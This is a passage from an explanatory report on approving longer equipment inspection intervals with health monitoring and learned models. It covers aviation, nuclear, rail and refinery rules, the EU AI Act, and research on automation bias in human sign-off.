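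Limiting how much each release can lengthen an interval reduces the damage from a bad version. Shortening an interval needs no such limit. If releases are frequent, small increases can still add up to a large one. The operator can prevent this by measuring the limit from the last interval supported by inspection evidence, rather than from the interval set by the previous release.

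## Who approves longer intervals in aviation

An airline needs approval to lengthen an inspection interval, even if a model supports the change. The interval comes from a chain of documents, and different people approve each one. If the airline uses health monitoring to justify the change, the monitoring system's design needs approval, and so does the airline's use of it. Most of these rules apply equally to a simple alert threshold and a learned model.

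### From the manufacturer's schedule to the airline's programme

When a new aircraft type nears certification, the manufacturer, its main suppliers and the regulators draw up the first maintenance schedule. They use MSG-3, the industry's standard method for choosing scheduled tasks, which grew out of the same airline work as reliability-centred maintenance. Manufacturers later revise this schedule, called the Maintenance Review Board Report, under Issue Paper 44.

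According to Rajamani, the manufacturer also lists mandatory tasks, such as replacing certain parts after a set amount of use, in a separate Airworthiness Limitations Section. It then combines the two lists in a Maintenance Planning Document, and each airline builds its own detailed programme from that.

The interval's place in this chain determines who can approve a change to it. The table shows the usual arrangement for a US airline.

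| What would change | Who proposes it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A task in the Maintenance Review Board Report | The manufacturer, using operators' data | The regulators on the review board |
| An airworthiness limitation | The manufacturer | The regulator's certification staff |
| An airline's own interval | The airline | The airline itself, within a reliability programme accepted by the FAA, or the FAA directly |
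| Monitoring equipment on the aircraft | The manufacturer or another holder of a design approval | The regulator's certification staff |
| Use of monitoring for maintenance credit | The airline | The FAA office that oversees the airline |

A change to the Maintenance Review Board's report can affect every airline that flies the aircraft type, whereas a reliability programme covers only one airline's fleet. An airline can't use its reliability programme to extend an airworthiness limitation.

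Some tasks have two limits, such as 500 flight hours or 300 flights, whichever comes first. Issue Paper 44 did not say how to lengthen these limits. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed that manufacturers assess each limit separately, and its list of issue papers includes one on this subject dated May of that year. Separate assessment makes sense because wear over a given number of flight hours can depend on the number of take-offs.

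In November 2026, the FAA adopted a rule that will let owners of single-engine turbine aeroplanes follow the manufacturer's inspection programme or develop their own, subject to FAA approval (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbine Aircraft*). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

### MSG-3 Level 3: replacing a classic task

MSG-3 originally had two levels of analysis. At Level 1, analysts decide how serious each functional failure would be. At Level 2, they choose a scheduled task, now called the classic task, for each cause of failure. At Level 3, which was added later, they assess whether health monitoring can replace the classic task.

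Take a filter in a hydraulic system as an invented example. At Level 1, the analysts find that a clogged filter would delay flights but not endanger them. At Level 2, they schedule a check every 1,000 flight hours. The manufacturer then proposes a sensor that measures the pressure drop across the filter, which rises as dirt builds up. Level 3 has three possible outcomes:

- **Full alternative:** The sensor serves every purpose of the check, so the scheduled check disappears.
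- **Hybrid:** The sensor finds clogging but not a torn filter, so technicians still check for tears, perhaps every 3,000 hours.
- **No credit:** The sensor does not give enough warning, and the check stays at 1,000 hours.

The IMRBPB, an international board of regulators, introduced Level 3 in Issue Paper 180 (2018). Its Issue Paper 197 (2021) clarified which parts of a monitoring system need certification, and Issue Paper 211 (2023) addressed how to determine whether monitoring is effective. The manufacturer selects the monitoring function under the procedures handbook for the aircraft's maintenance programme, so an airline can't simply substitute its own model for a task in the report.

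The IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) limits monitoring to non-safety tasks and excludes candidates for certification maintenance requirements, the checks on which an aircraft's original safety approval may depend. An EASA representative noted at the IMRBPB (2024) annual meeting that Level 3 covers aircraft systems but not structures.

These limits would rule out replacing inspections through Level 3 in the hardest cases described earlier, however accurate the model. The threads on Alaska 261's stabilizer screw protected against a catastrophic failure, and the cracked lugs on the UPS MD-11 were part of the structure.

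The limits also explain why the helicopter industry has shown little interest. According to earlier board minutes published by EASA, most components monitored on helicopters have safety-related failure causes, which fall outside Level 3. A separate paper on helicopter monitoring for credit had been in place since 2017, but nobody had used it for a certified system by the time of those minutes.

When monitoring is a full alternative, no fixed interval remains, so approval means something different. At the IMRBPB (2025) meeting, a representative of the United Arab Emirates' regulator described such monitoring as a scheduled task with a continuous interval. EASA's representative thought it was neither scheduled nor unscheduled maintenance and would need continuous oversight. A one-time approval based on the evidence available that day would not provide that oversight.

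### Who answers for the model on the ground

Aircraft send much of their monitoring data to computers on the ground, and a learned model would often run there. Early users of Issue Paper 180 disagreed about whether the certification staff who approve the aircraft also had to certify the ground equipment. Issue Paper 197 settled the question by adding the word "on-aircraft" to describe the features these staff certify.

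Airbus and Boeing each proposed a fuller division of responsibility. Under Airbus's proposal, the manufacturer would identify the components, measurements and alert criteria from which the model is developed. The airline's national authority would then approve the effectiveness and reliability of the methods used on the ground, and the manufacturer would not need to take part. Boeing's proposal would make the airline responsible for collecting and processing data on the ground, and for finding another way to collect data when transmission fails. The airline would need its local regulator to approve these procedures.

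The IMRBPB considered both proposals too detailed for MSG-3, though manufacturers may use them in their own handbooks. Under either proposal, the people who certify the aircraft would not certify the learned model. Two airlines using the same model could also get different decisions from their authorities.

The FAA gives the manufacturer a larger role. Its *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (AC 43-218, 2022) recommends that the holder of the design approval set minimum standards for data analysis, including analysis done on the ground. Ground equipment should be as accurate and trustworthy as the rest of the monitoring chain. The airline may hire the manufacturer or another company to run the programme but remains responsible for the result.

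This equipment often includes ordinary commercial computers and software that were not developed to aviation standards. Rajamani traces the FAA's approach to this problem to its 2003 guidance on helicopter monitors, which suggested dissimilar hardware, parallel routes for the data and independently developed software. This protection may be weaker for learned models, because two independently written programs can share a weakness if their models were trained on data from the same engines.

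### The nine questions in ARP7122

Level 3 requires a classic task to replace, but there may be no such task for a monitor designed into a new engine. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, addressed this case in May 2025 with ARP7122, a recommended practice for obtaining airworthiness credit.

The practice reduces the design work to nine questions. The applicant must justify the monitoring solution in question 1. Questions 2 to 7 concern its design and the safeguards against its failure. The applicant must give success criteria in question 4 and may need to consult SAE's existing guidance on aircraft development and safety assessment to answer question 6. Questions 8 and 9 cover documentation, maintenance of the monitoring system and continued checks that it works.

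The oil-debris monitor might be justified because it reduces the number of magnet inspections. The designer would then have to define success, perhaps as finding 99% of spalling bearings at least 50 hours before failure, and explain what protects the engine if the sensor fails. Once the monitor is in service, teardowns could show whether it still meets the 99% target.

The practice gives no number for that target. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (SAE International, 2025) leaves open, in its scope statement, the question "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The applicant and the regulator have to agree on the system's criticality and the safeguards. This flexibility is reasonable for a practice that covers military and commercial aircraft of every kind, but it leaves the central decision about an interval model to negotiation. An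 applicant can answer all nine questions without knowing whether a regulator will accept the evidence.

### AC 43-218 and authorisation D302

AC 43-218, which received an editorial update in December 2025, sets out how a US operator can get permission to use health monitoring for credit. The circular is guidance, not law, so operators may comply with the underlying regulations in another way. An operator that chooses the FAA's method should follow it in all important respects.

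The process has four main steps:

1. The holder of the design approval obtains certification for the monitoring system. "Certified for credit" means that the system has design approval to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practices.
2. The airline identifies the aircraft and the systems it wants to monitor, states how it will use the data, and writes procedures for training, data security and missing readings.
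3. It notifies its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to use the monitoring for credit. The office can use that time to consult certification and maintenance specialists.
4. If satisfied, the FAA issues D302, an entry in the airline's operations specifications, which set out what that airline may do.

An airline doesn't need this authorisation for extra tasks it sets itself, as long as they don't affect airworthiness. It could therefore run a model without going through the D302 process if the model only suggests such tasks.

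The amount of protection required depends on the criticality of the "root system", the part of the aircraft being monitored (the tyres, for a tyre-pressure monitor). The designer considers what would happen if that system failed, and sets standards for sampling, transmission and analysis to match. When monitoring fulfils an airworthiness limitation, a certification maintenance requirement or certain other mandatory rules, the criticality is automatically "Critical".

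The circular therefore allows for safety-related uses that the IMRBPB excludes from Level 3. An applicant would still need the relevant design approval, and the circular does not relax any existing regulation.

The circular is less clear about software updates. The airline must have a procedure for assessing how changes to its monitored fleet affect the authorisation, but the circular does not mention retraining a model. If every retrained version needed a new 90-day notice, an engine flying 3,000 hours a year would run about 740 hours before the new version could support any credit. Without any notice requirement, however, the airline could replace the model that the FAA had reviewed with a quite different one. The airline and the FAA would benefit from agreeing in advance on which changes require another review.

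### Missing data and missed faults

A monitor can support a longer interval only while its data arrive. The airline should identify any data loss as early as possible, through an automatic alert or a trained technician. If too much data is missing, technicians may have to return to the classic task, whose interval is the fallback in practice. If the aircraft has stored the readings on board, the system may be able to use them to fill the gap later.

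The airline also needs to know whether the aircraft can fly with a broken monitor. Every airline has a minimum equipment list, which sets out what equipment may be out of order at departure and under what conditions. The designer can seek an entry for the onboard monitoring system. Ground computers don't appear on these lists, so the airline needs a separate procedure for their failure.

Gaps in the data can also bias a fleet-wide analysis. If aircraft on remote desert routes send less data, a model's estimate of fleet wear may be low partly because the hardest-worked aircraft are underrepresented. Under FAA guidance, the airline should account for gaps within the limits the designer allows, but the guidance does not prescribe a statistical method for doing so.

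Airlines that must have a Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System, an internal programme for checking whether maintenance works, should connect health monitoring to it. Operators without one should report two kinds of error to the FAA and the designer:

- a fault that the monitor should have found, but that maintenance revealed
- a fault that the monitor reported, but that a workshop test did not confirm

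These reports would also help prevent the labelling errors described earlier, since they separate real defects from false alerts. But if technicians open the machine only after an alert, they may not find or report a missed defect until the part fails. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works.

### Moving the alert instead of the interval

With health monitoring, an airline can delay maintenance by changing the level at which the monitor raises an alert, without changing an interval in the schedule.

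FAA guidance illustrates this with brake wear. A designer might set the alert at 2% of the brake's wear allowance remaining, while an airline removes the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. The airline's limit is stricter and only brings the work forward. Moving the alert from 2% to 1% would be an escalation because it would let the brake wear further.

If an approved programme is based on alert levels, the airline may relax them only through its reliability programme, under AC 120-17, and only if the system is certified for credit. The airline therefore has to justify a new alert level much as it would justify a longer interval.

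In a learned interval model, the risk limit is the threshold. Raising it lengthens the interval without changing the software, so the FAA also needs to review the risk limit.

### Who may make the decision

AC 43-218 distinguishes between judging one aircraft and changing a programme. A technician who uses monitoring data as the only evidence that a pump works, instead of opening a panel and testing it, is making an airworthiness determination. The person responsible for that determination needs certification under Part 65, the FAA's rules for mechanics and repairmen. This is usually an airframe and powerplant certificate, but a repairman certificate is enough at airlines, repair stations and some smaller operators.

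An engineer who uses the same data to extend the whole fleet's inspection interval from 100 hours to 500 may not need a Part 65 certificate. The FAA reasons that people who adjust the programme act under the airline's own certificate, but they still need training in the health-monitoring programme.

There is a case for this, because the technician's decision can take effect the same evening, while the engineer's programme change should first go through the reliability programme. The engineer's mistake would affect every aircraft, and the fleet's protection against it depends on how carefully the reliability programme examines the evidence.

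A mechanic's certificate would add only part of the expertise needed to review a learned model. A good mechanic may know exactly how a bearing fails but have no experience testing a model's calibration or working with censored data. The training topics in the circular include alerts, records, missing data and tracking parts moved between monitored and unmonitored aircraft, but not model validation. An airline that wants a competent review would have to add that training itself or bring in someone who has it.

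The second restriction is that monitoring may not replace the inspection of Required Inspection Items. These are maintenance jobs in which a mistake could endanger the aircraft, so an authorised inspector who did not do the work has to check it. For example, if a mechanic refits a flight control but leaves out a locking pin, the control could move normally until the fastener came loose, and a sensor that measures only movement would not detect the mistake.

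### Rules for learned systems

AC 43-218 covers the whole monitoring chain but has no separate requirements for machine learning. Industry representatives asked at the 2024 IMRBPB meeting how far operators could rely on AI to replace classic maintenance tasks.

EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice is a consultation document, and its proposals have no regulatory effect until EASA adopts them. It sets out general requirements, which EASA still has to fit into the rules for individual fields such as maintenance.

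The proposal builds on EASA's 2024 concept paper. The paper grouped applications by how much authority people keep, from systems that only assist a person to systems that act largely on their own. It called for evidence about the training data and how developers trained and tested the model, and it required people to be able to oversee the result. A model that recommends an interval to an engineer would probably count as assistance, although it has much more influence than an assistant if the engineer accepts every recommendation.

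The concept paper covered models trained beforehand and frozen at approval, and excluded those that continue to learn in operation. A retrained interval model would need assessment as a new version, and a continually learning one could not be approved under that guidance.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA similarly distinguished "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It also insisted that people, not the software, remain responsible. The roadmap describes how the FAA intends to develop its policy and contains no test for approving an inspection interval. For a US airline, AC 43-218 and the reliability programme give more practical guidance.

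### The complaint and the case for caution

Airlines have a large financial interest in easier approval. They spent $94 billion on maintenance in 2023, about 11% of their total expenses, according to figures Rajamani cites from IATA, their trade association. He describes certification as a barrier to wider use of health monitoring. IATA complained in *From Aircraft Health Monitoring to Aircraft Health Management* (2023) that certified credit still lacked recognition and that airlines had little freedom to base maintenance on health indicators or predictions.

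Level 3's slow start gives this complaint some support. Six years after Issue Paper 180, EASA's representative at the IMRBPB meeting called the state of its applications "very vague". A year later, Boeing told the IMRBPB that it had approved maintenance reports that included health monitoring, but it was too early to judge how well the monitoring worked. Airbus was still in a trial phase, expected its first applications by the end of 2025, and thought the effort would probably focus on next-generation aircraft.

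Part of the delay may come from the design of the process rather than from reluctance by regulators. The manufacturer, the certification staff, the airline and its local authority all have a role, and each may wait for another to say what evidence is enough. Rajamani, who is active in SAE's standards committees, argues that the recent guidance makes it harder to claim that regulators oppose health monitoring. His argument seems fair, but the guidance leaves the amount of evidence to negotiation, so the cost remains uncertain.

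One reason for caution is that the airline keeps the money saved by a longer interval, while passengers and crew bear much of the danger if the interval is too long. Another is that there are no operating results yet on how well Level 3 monitoring performs. Regulatory approval does not guarantee safety either, since the FAA approved the intervals that contributed to the loss of Alaska 261.

Caution is easiest to justify for tasks that prevent dangerous failures. If a failure would only delay a flight, the airline bears most of the loss, so the complaint about slow approval is stronger. But someone must first classify the failure correctly. Boeing's 2011 assessment of bearing failures in the MD-11's engine mount shows how much can depend on that judgement, although the connection between those failures and the 2025 crash remains unsettled.

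An airline can collect evidence before it receives credit by running the model in parallel with the approved schedule. If the results are good, it can request a hybrid with a modestly longer interval, which is a smaller request than a full alternative. The remaining inspections then continue to test the model after approval.

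## Approval in nuclear power, railways and other industries

An airline needs a regulator's agreement at several points before monitoring data can lengthen an inspection interval. A US nuclear plant, by contrast, gets one approval for a method and then changes most of its test intervals itself. US railroads must follow inspection frequencies set by federal regulation unless the regulator waives them. Refinery owners set their own intervals, largely under industry codes.

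| What changes | Who proposes | Evidence | Who can refuse | How the change is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between safety tests at a US nuclear plant | The plant's engineers | Test history and a calculated change in accident risk | A panel of plant staff, subject to later audits by the regulator | The panel restores the earlier interval if its length contributed to a failed test |
| Frequency of visual track inspections in the US | The railroads | Monthly measurements of the track, with limits on the defect rate | The regulator | The railroad returns to the legal frequency when the defect rate passes a limit; the regulator can also pause or rescind the waiver |
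| Inspection interval for a pressure vessel in a process plant | The owner's inspection team | Wall thickness, corrosion rate and the likely harm from a leak | The responsible engineer and inspector, and in some places a public authority | The team reassesses the risk after bad readings or a process change |

Engineers developed these arrangements without learned models in mind. A model would supply estimates within them, and the existing reviewers would have to judge the model.

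### Nuclear plants: one approval for a method

The technical specifications in a nuclear plant's licence list the safety equipment that has to work and the tests, called surveillances, that check it. Much of this equipment stands idle until an emergency, so its failures are hidden.

Under the older arrangement, the licence also fixed how often each test took place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Notice of Availability of Technical Specification Improvement To Relocate Surveillance Frequencies* (2009) gave plants a model application, known as TSTF-425, for changing this. A plant that adopts it keeps the tests in its licence but moves most of their frequencies into a Surveillance Frequency Control Program, which the plant runs. The NRC approves the move by amending the licence, as it did after Arkansas Nuclear One applied in 2018 for its Unit 1. By early 2022, the NRC had approved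 the programme for every operating US reactor.

The plant can then change an interval without asking the NRC again, provided it follows *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (NEI 04-10, 2007). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote the method, and the NRC approved it.

The engineers normally propose the next longer standard interval, such as three months instead of one. If the plant has already lengthened the interval under the programme, they first need at least three satisfactory tests in a row, or two if the interval exceeds six months. They also check whether the plant has promised the NRC that it will keep the present interval.

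They then review the test record, the manufacturer's advice, industry codes and any harsh operating conditions. They also consider whether the test itself helps keep the equipment in order, which is easy to overlook. For example, running a pump lubricates its bearings, and operating a switch wipes oxide off its contacts. Where a test has this effect, testing less often could raise the failure rate, and failure data from the old interval would then understate the risk.

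### The risk calculation

The engineers also calculate the effect on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways in which equipment failures could lead to an accident. If a standby pump fails at a rate λ and the plant tests it every T hours, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. For two pumps tested one straight after the other, the chance that both have failed independently is

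λ²T² / 3

Tripling the interval triples the first figure and multiplies the second by nine. Testing the pumps at evenly spaced times instead lowers the factor from 1/3 to 5/24, which cuts the chance of an independent double failure by more than a third.

In an invented example, a nuclear plant has two standby pumps. Each fails on average once in 100,000 hours of standby, and 5% of failures disable both at once. The pumps are needed in an emergency once in 1,000 years, and the reactor core is damaged if neither starts. The operator wants to test them quarterly instead of monthly.

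| Failure rate | Chance both are dead, monthly tests | Chance both are dead, quarterly tests | Added risk of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.020% | 0.071% | 0.5 in a million |
| Three times the estimate | 0.071% | 0.31% | 2.4 in a million |

Under NEI 04-10, a single change must add less than one in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage, and less than one in ten million to that of a large early release of radioactivity. All changes together must add less than ten times those amounts. The quarterly test meets these limits at the estimated failure rate.

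The engineers must also repeat the calculation with the failure rate tripled, and the result, shown in the last row, fails the test. The plant may still go ahead if it can give other reasons for confidence, such as good experience with the same type of pump at longer intervals. The numerical limit is therefore firm for the best estimate, but judgement can override it in the calculation that allows for error in that estimate.

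A learned model could supply the failure rate, λ. If it halved the estimated rate in this example, the added risk would fall by more than half. NEI accepts failure rates from recognised sources or the plant's own data, and it gives no separate test for a learned estimate. A longer interval makes failures that develop during standby more likely, but not those caused by the strain of starting. As a cautious default, NEI requires engineers who can't separate the two to treat every failure as a standby failure.

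NEI 04-10 dates from 2007, long before the NRC published its 2023 strategic plan for AI. The plan ranks uses of AI by autonomy, from software that gives people insight to software that acts alone. A model that supplies λ to a panel would rank near the low end, even though its estimate might determine the panel's decision.

### The panel and later monitoring

The proposal then goes to an expert panel, which can approve it, reject it or ask for a phased introduction. NEI calls the panel "independent" in one place and "integrated" in another, and "integrated" fits better. Its sample form lists the plant's engineering, maintenance and operations managers, a risk engineer, the coordinators for maintenance rules, scheduling and testing, and a specialist in the equipment. They know the plant well, but they work for the company that saves money by testing less. Members don't have to sign the form,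 and the minutes of the meeting serve as the record instead.

After the change, the plant must watch for deterioration and still run enough tests to produce useful data. If a test on a lengthened interval gives a poor result, engineers assess whether the longer interval contributed. If it did, the panel must restore the earlier interval. The rule for reversal is clear, but the plant's own staff decide whether it applies.

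The test record provides little support for a new interval. Three tests without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 63% per test, by the zero-failure calculation used earlier for engines. NEI acknowledges that a plant may need several years to collect statistically meaningful data at a new interval. Approval therefore depends mainly on the risk model and on wider experience with similar equipment.

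The plant also leaves a change out of its running total of added risk if the risk model doesn't represent the equipment directly and a rough upper estimate puts the added risk below one in ten million per year. Fifty such changes could use up half the cumulative limit without being counted in the total.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still decides some cases itself. Hope Creek, a plant in New Jersey, already had a frequency programme when it applied to the NRC in May 2024. The NRC then amended the plant's licence to lengthen certain intervals from 18 to 24 months and others from 36 to 48. The Technical Specifications Task Force, the industry group behind TSTF-425, has also written guidance for one-time extensions because a full evaluation takes considerable resources.

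### Railways: measured defects in exchange for fewer visual inspections

US regulations require a visual inspection twice a week on most busy track. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* explains that railroads may run automated inspections as often as they like but need a waiver to cut the visual ones.

The automated systems in the waiver measure track geometry, which includes the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. Software compares each measurement with the legal limit for the speed allowed on that track. These systems find existing defects but do not predict new ones. A railroad could fit a model to its monthly measurements and forecast when a stretch of track will exceed a limit, but the waiver does not require such a forecast or allow the railroad to use one to lengthen an inspection interval.

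In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for a large reduction in visual inspections. The FRA (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December, for five years, to any railroad that accepts the conditions.

| | Regulation | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
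| Automated geometry inspections | No general requirement | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Response to the most serious geometry defects | Immediate | Within 48 hours | On notification |
| Response to other geometry defects | Immediate | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |

The railway can respond by lowering the speed limit until a crew repairs the track. The most serious defects are those that require a speed limit at least two classes lower. The response period starts only when a qualified person has validated the data. FRA requires a prompt review but sets no limit in hours, so the actual delay could be longer than the table indicates.

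### What the railway pilots showed

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approved the first test programmes in 2018. According to the FRA (2023), six of the largest freight railroads had run one by January 2023 to test whether automated inspections could justify fewer visual ones. The FRA (2021) had earlier reported no derailments related to track geometry on any of the test territories.

These results are better evidence on the effects of adding automated inspections than of removing visual ones. In its 2025 decision, FRA notes that several railroads never went below the legally required number of visual inspections during the tests. A count of geometry-related derailments also leaves out those with other causes, such as a broken joint, which visual inspections might have prevented.

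*Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* quotes figures from BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads. Automated systems identified 99.5% of the geometry defects found on its network in 2019. This is strong evidence that machines find geometry defects better than people do, but it doesn't show how many other defects a railroad would miss if fewer people inspected the track.

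The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes, the track workers' union, bases its objection on those other defects. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) quotes the union's claim that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track-related defects, leaving 74% to human inspectors. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) cites a test in which automated inspection found 200 times more defects than visual inspection. Both figures come from interested parties, but both could be true, since a machine can find a huge number of defects but only of a few kinds.

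The two sides disagree less about the engineering than about the schedule. The railroads accept in their fact sheet that people are best at inspecting vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the castings where two rails cross). The union also wants more automated inspections, but without any cut in visual ones. FRA told Congress in 2023 that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by its track rules, according to Railway Age's *FRA to Congress*.

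In June 2025, Larsen and Titus (2025), the senior Democrats on the House transport and rail committees, urged the government to refuse the waiver. They objected to the inspection frequency and the 72 hours allowed for repairs, and FRA tightened both.

Visual inspections also have weaknesses, and a legal minimum of two a week doesn't ensure that they are careful. Three people died when an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, in September 2021. Investigators partly blamed worn rail and other track defects, which the inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*.

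### Refusal, reversal and the courts

Courts can overturn FRA's refusals. In January 2021 FRA granted BNSF a waiver to reduce visual inspections on 4,635 miles of track, but it later refused to extend the waiver to other routes. BNSF sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that the refusal was arbitrary and capricious (Judge Smith, *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*). FRA reconsidered and refused again, and in June 2024 the court reversed that decision too (Smith, 2024). A regulator that wants to keep the shorter interval therefore has to give adequate reasons.

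The 2025 waiver includes an automatic fallback. The railroad must keep geometry defects at or below 2 per 100 miles tested, and the most serious ones at or below 0.1 per 100 miles. It calculates both rates by the Saturday after each automated inspection. If either exceeds its limit, visual inspections return to the legal frequency the next week and stay there until both rates are within the limits again. The AAR had proposed allowing two bad months first.

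The railroad can propose which lines to group together for this calculation, and the grouping can determine whether the fallback is triggered. One serious defect is enough to trigger it in a group with 500 miles tested, where the rate is 0.2, but not in a group with 1,000 miles, where the rate is 0.1. A bad stretch can also go unnoticed in a large group. If 100 miles have 12 defects and the other 900 have six, the group's rate is 1.8, within the limit, although the bad stretch alone is at six times the limit. FRA tells railroads to consider similarities in traffic and operation when they form groups, and lets them change the groups only once a year.

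To prevent manipulation, the agency's decision also forbids railroads from lowering the speed limit just before an automated run, which would make the same track legal at the lower speed, and then raising it afterwards without repairing anything.

The trigger's main weakness is that it measures only geometry. Both rates could stay low even if fewer visual inspections let cracked joints go unnoticed. FRA partly addresses this by requiring a report of every derailment within 24 hours and by keeping the power to pause a railroad's waiver even if the railroad meets every condition.

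FRA states that data from a railroad that adds automated inspections but keeps all its visual ones can't show that cutting visual inspections is safe. Similarly, the derailments on Norfolk Southern's line near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 11 August and 23 October 2026 are not evidence against cutting them. The line came under the waiver on 2 August, but the railroad says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region, the Altoona Mirror reported on 30 October.

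CSX, another large railroad, planned to use the waiver on more than 3,000 route miles from July 2026, according to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. FRA will review the first year's results before it considers allowing fewer than one visual inspection a week.

### Risk-based inspection in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants contain thousands of vessels and pipes that corrode at different rates. Risk-based inspection directs the most effort to those where a leak is both likely and harmful. The American Petroleum Institute describes what such a programme needs in its recommended practice API 580, and gives a method of calculation in API 581. The basic formula for the probability of failure is

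P(t) = gff × F × D(t)

Here gff is the generic failure frequency for that type of equipment, F reflects how well the site manages safety, and D is a damage factor that grows as the wall corrodes. The risk is P(t) multiplied by the consequences of a failure. The team sets a risk target and schedules an inspection before the risk reaches it.

A learned model could estimate the corrosion rate from temperature, flow and the chemistry of the fluid. Suppose a vessel's wall is 12 mm thick and must not fall below 8 mm. At 0.2 mm a year, it has 20 years left. If the model predicts 0.1 mm a year, the estimate rises to 40 years. When inspections are set at half the remaining life, the next one moves from year 10 to year 20. If the true rate is 0.4 mm a year, the wall reaches its limit in year 10, ten years before the inspection.

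API 581's standard thinning calculation guards against underestimating the thinning rate by giving some probability to rates two and four times the expected one. That probability depends on the quality of the evidence, and a more effective inspection shifts more of it to the expected rate. Treating a learned estimate as a careful measurement would remove much of this protection. The estimate needs particular care when the vessel has few thickness readings or its feedstock has changed.

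API 510, the institute's inspection code for pressure vessels, normally limits the internal inspection interval to ten years or half the remaining life, whichever is shorter. A risk-based assessment can justify a longer interval, but the engineer and the inspector must then review and approve the assessment at least every ten years. In the US, the federal process-safety rule requires inspection frequencies to follow manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice, and to increase where experience shows the need. It doesn't require a federal agency to approve each interval in advance. Some states and other countries give a public authority a larger role.

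### When the EU AI Act could apply

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, but it does not approve inspection intervals. A maintenance model can count as high-risk in two ways.

One route is the Act's list of high-risk uses. As adopted in 2024, it includes AI meant to serve as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model's purpose therefore matters as well as where it is used. A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. According to the Act's preamble, such components directly protect the infrastructure or people, for example by monitoring water pressure.

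It is difficult to decide whether an interval model at a power station or waterworks is a safety component. An operator could argue that the model only plans work, because it doesn't shut down a pump or sound an alarm. But if it postpones the inspection that would have found a dangerous crack, its error could lead to the same accident as a failed alarm. The argument for classifying it as a safety component is strongest when it replaces an inspection meant to prevent a dangerous failure, and weakest when it only adds alerts to save money.

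The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a preparatory task. A provider might claim this exemption for a model that drafts a schedule for an engineer. That claim would be hard to defend if the engineer normally accepted the draft, since the model would then materially influence the decision.

The list names road traffic but not railways, refineries or chemical plants. AI used there could come under the second route, which covers safety components of products that are subject to certain EU safety laws and need an independent conformity assessment. A separate program that schedules inspections may not be a component of any such product.

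Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret the output and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't set an acceptable failure risk or specify how much evidence is needed to justify a longer interval.

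Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. The duties will apply to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Civil aviation is not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, and most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products covered by EU aviation law. Instead, EU lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules. An airline with a learned interval model would therefore mainly follow the requirements of its aviation authority and whatever EASA adopts from its proposals on trustworthy AI.

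## What makes human sign-off effective

Sign-off is the recorded approval of an interval by a named person or body with the authority to refuse it. Regulations and industry codes largely specify who this is. They give much less guidance on how the reviewer should examine a model's recommendation, and a reviewer can sign hundreds of recommendations without making any machine safer.

### How approval becomes a formality

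Suppose an engineer has four hours to review 60 recommendations, or four minutes each. The screen shows each pump's number and new interval, but no vibration record. As far as anyone knows, the last 500 recommendations were sound. The engineer's department also has a target for reducing inspections, so the engineer has to explain a refusal the same week, whereas a bad approval may not cause a failure for a year.

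The savings are also easier to see than the risk. Boeing markets condition-based inspections as a replacement for fixed intervals on some fleets and advertises customer savings of $1.2 million a month, but nobody can produce a similar figure for the defects that a longer interval will miss.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It can lead an engineer to approve an interval that is too long because the model recommended it (an error of commission), or to ignore a noisy pump because the model raised no alert (an error of omission).

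### Experiments on deference

Most of the experimental evidence comes from other kinds of work, and none of the experiments described here involved engineers approving inspection intervals. For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system, find faults such as leaking valves, and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis, and a fourth group worked without one. The researchers told the students that the aid was imperfect and to check it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

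Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed that fault. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to discover the mistake, so requiring reviewers to open the data would not have stopped them. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent less time on each reading than those who rejected it.

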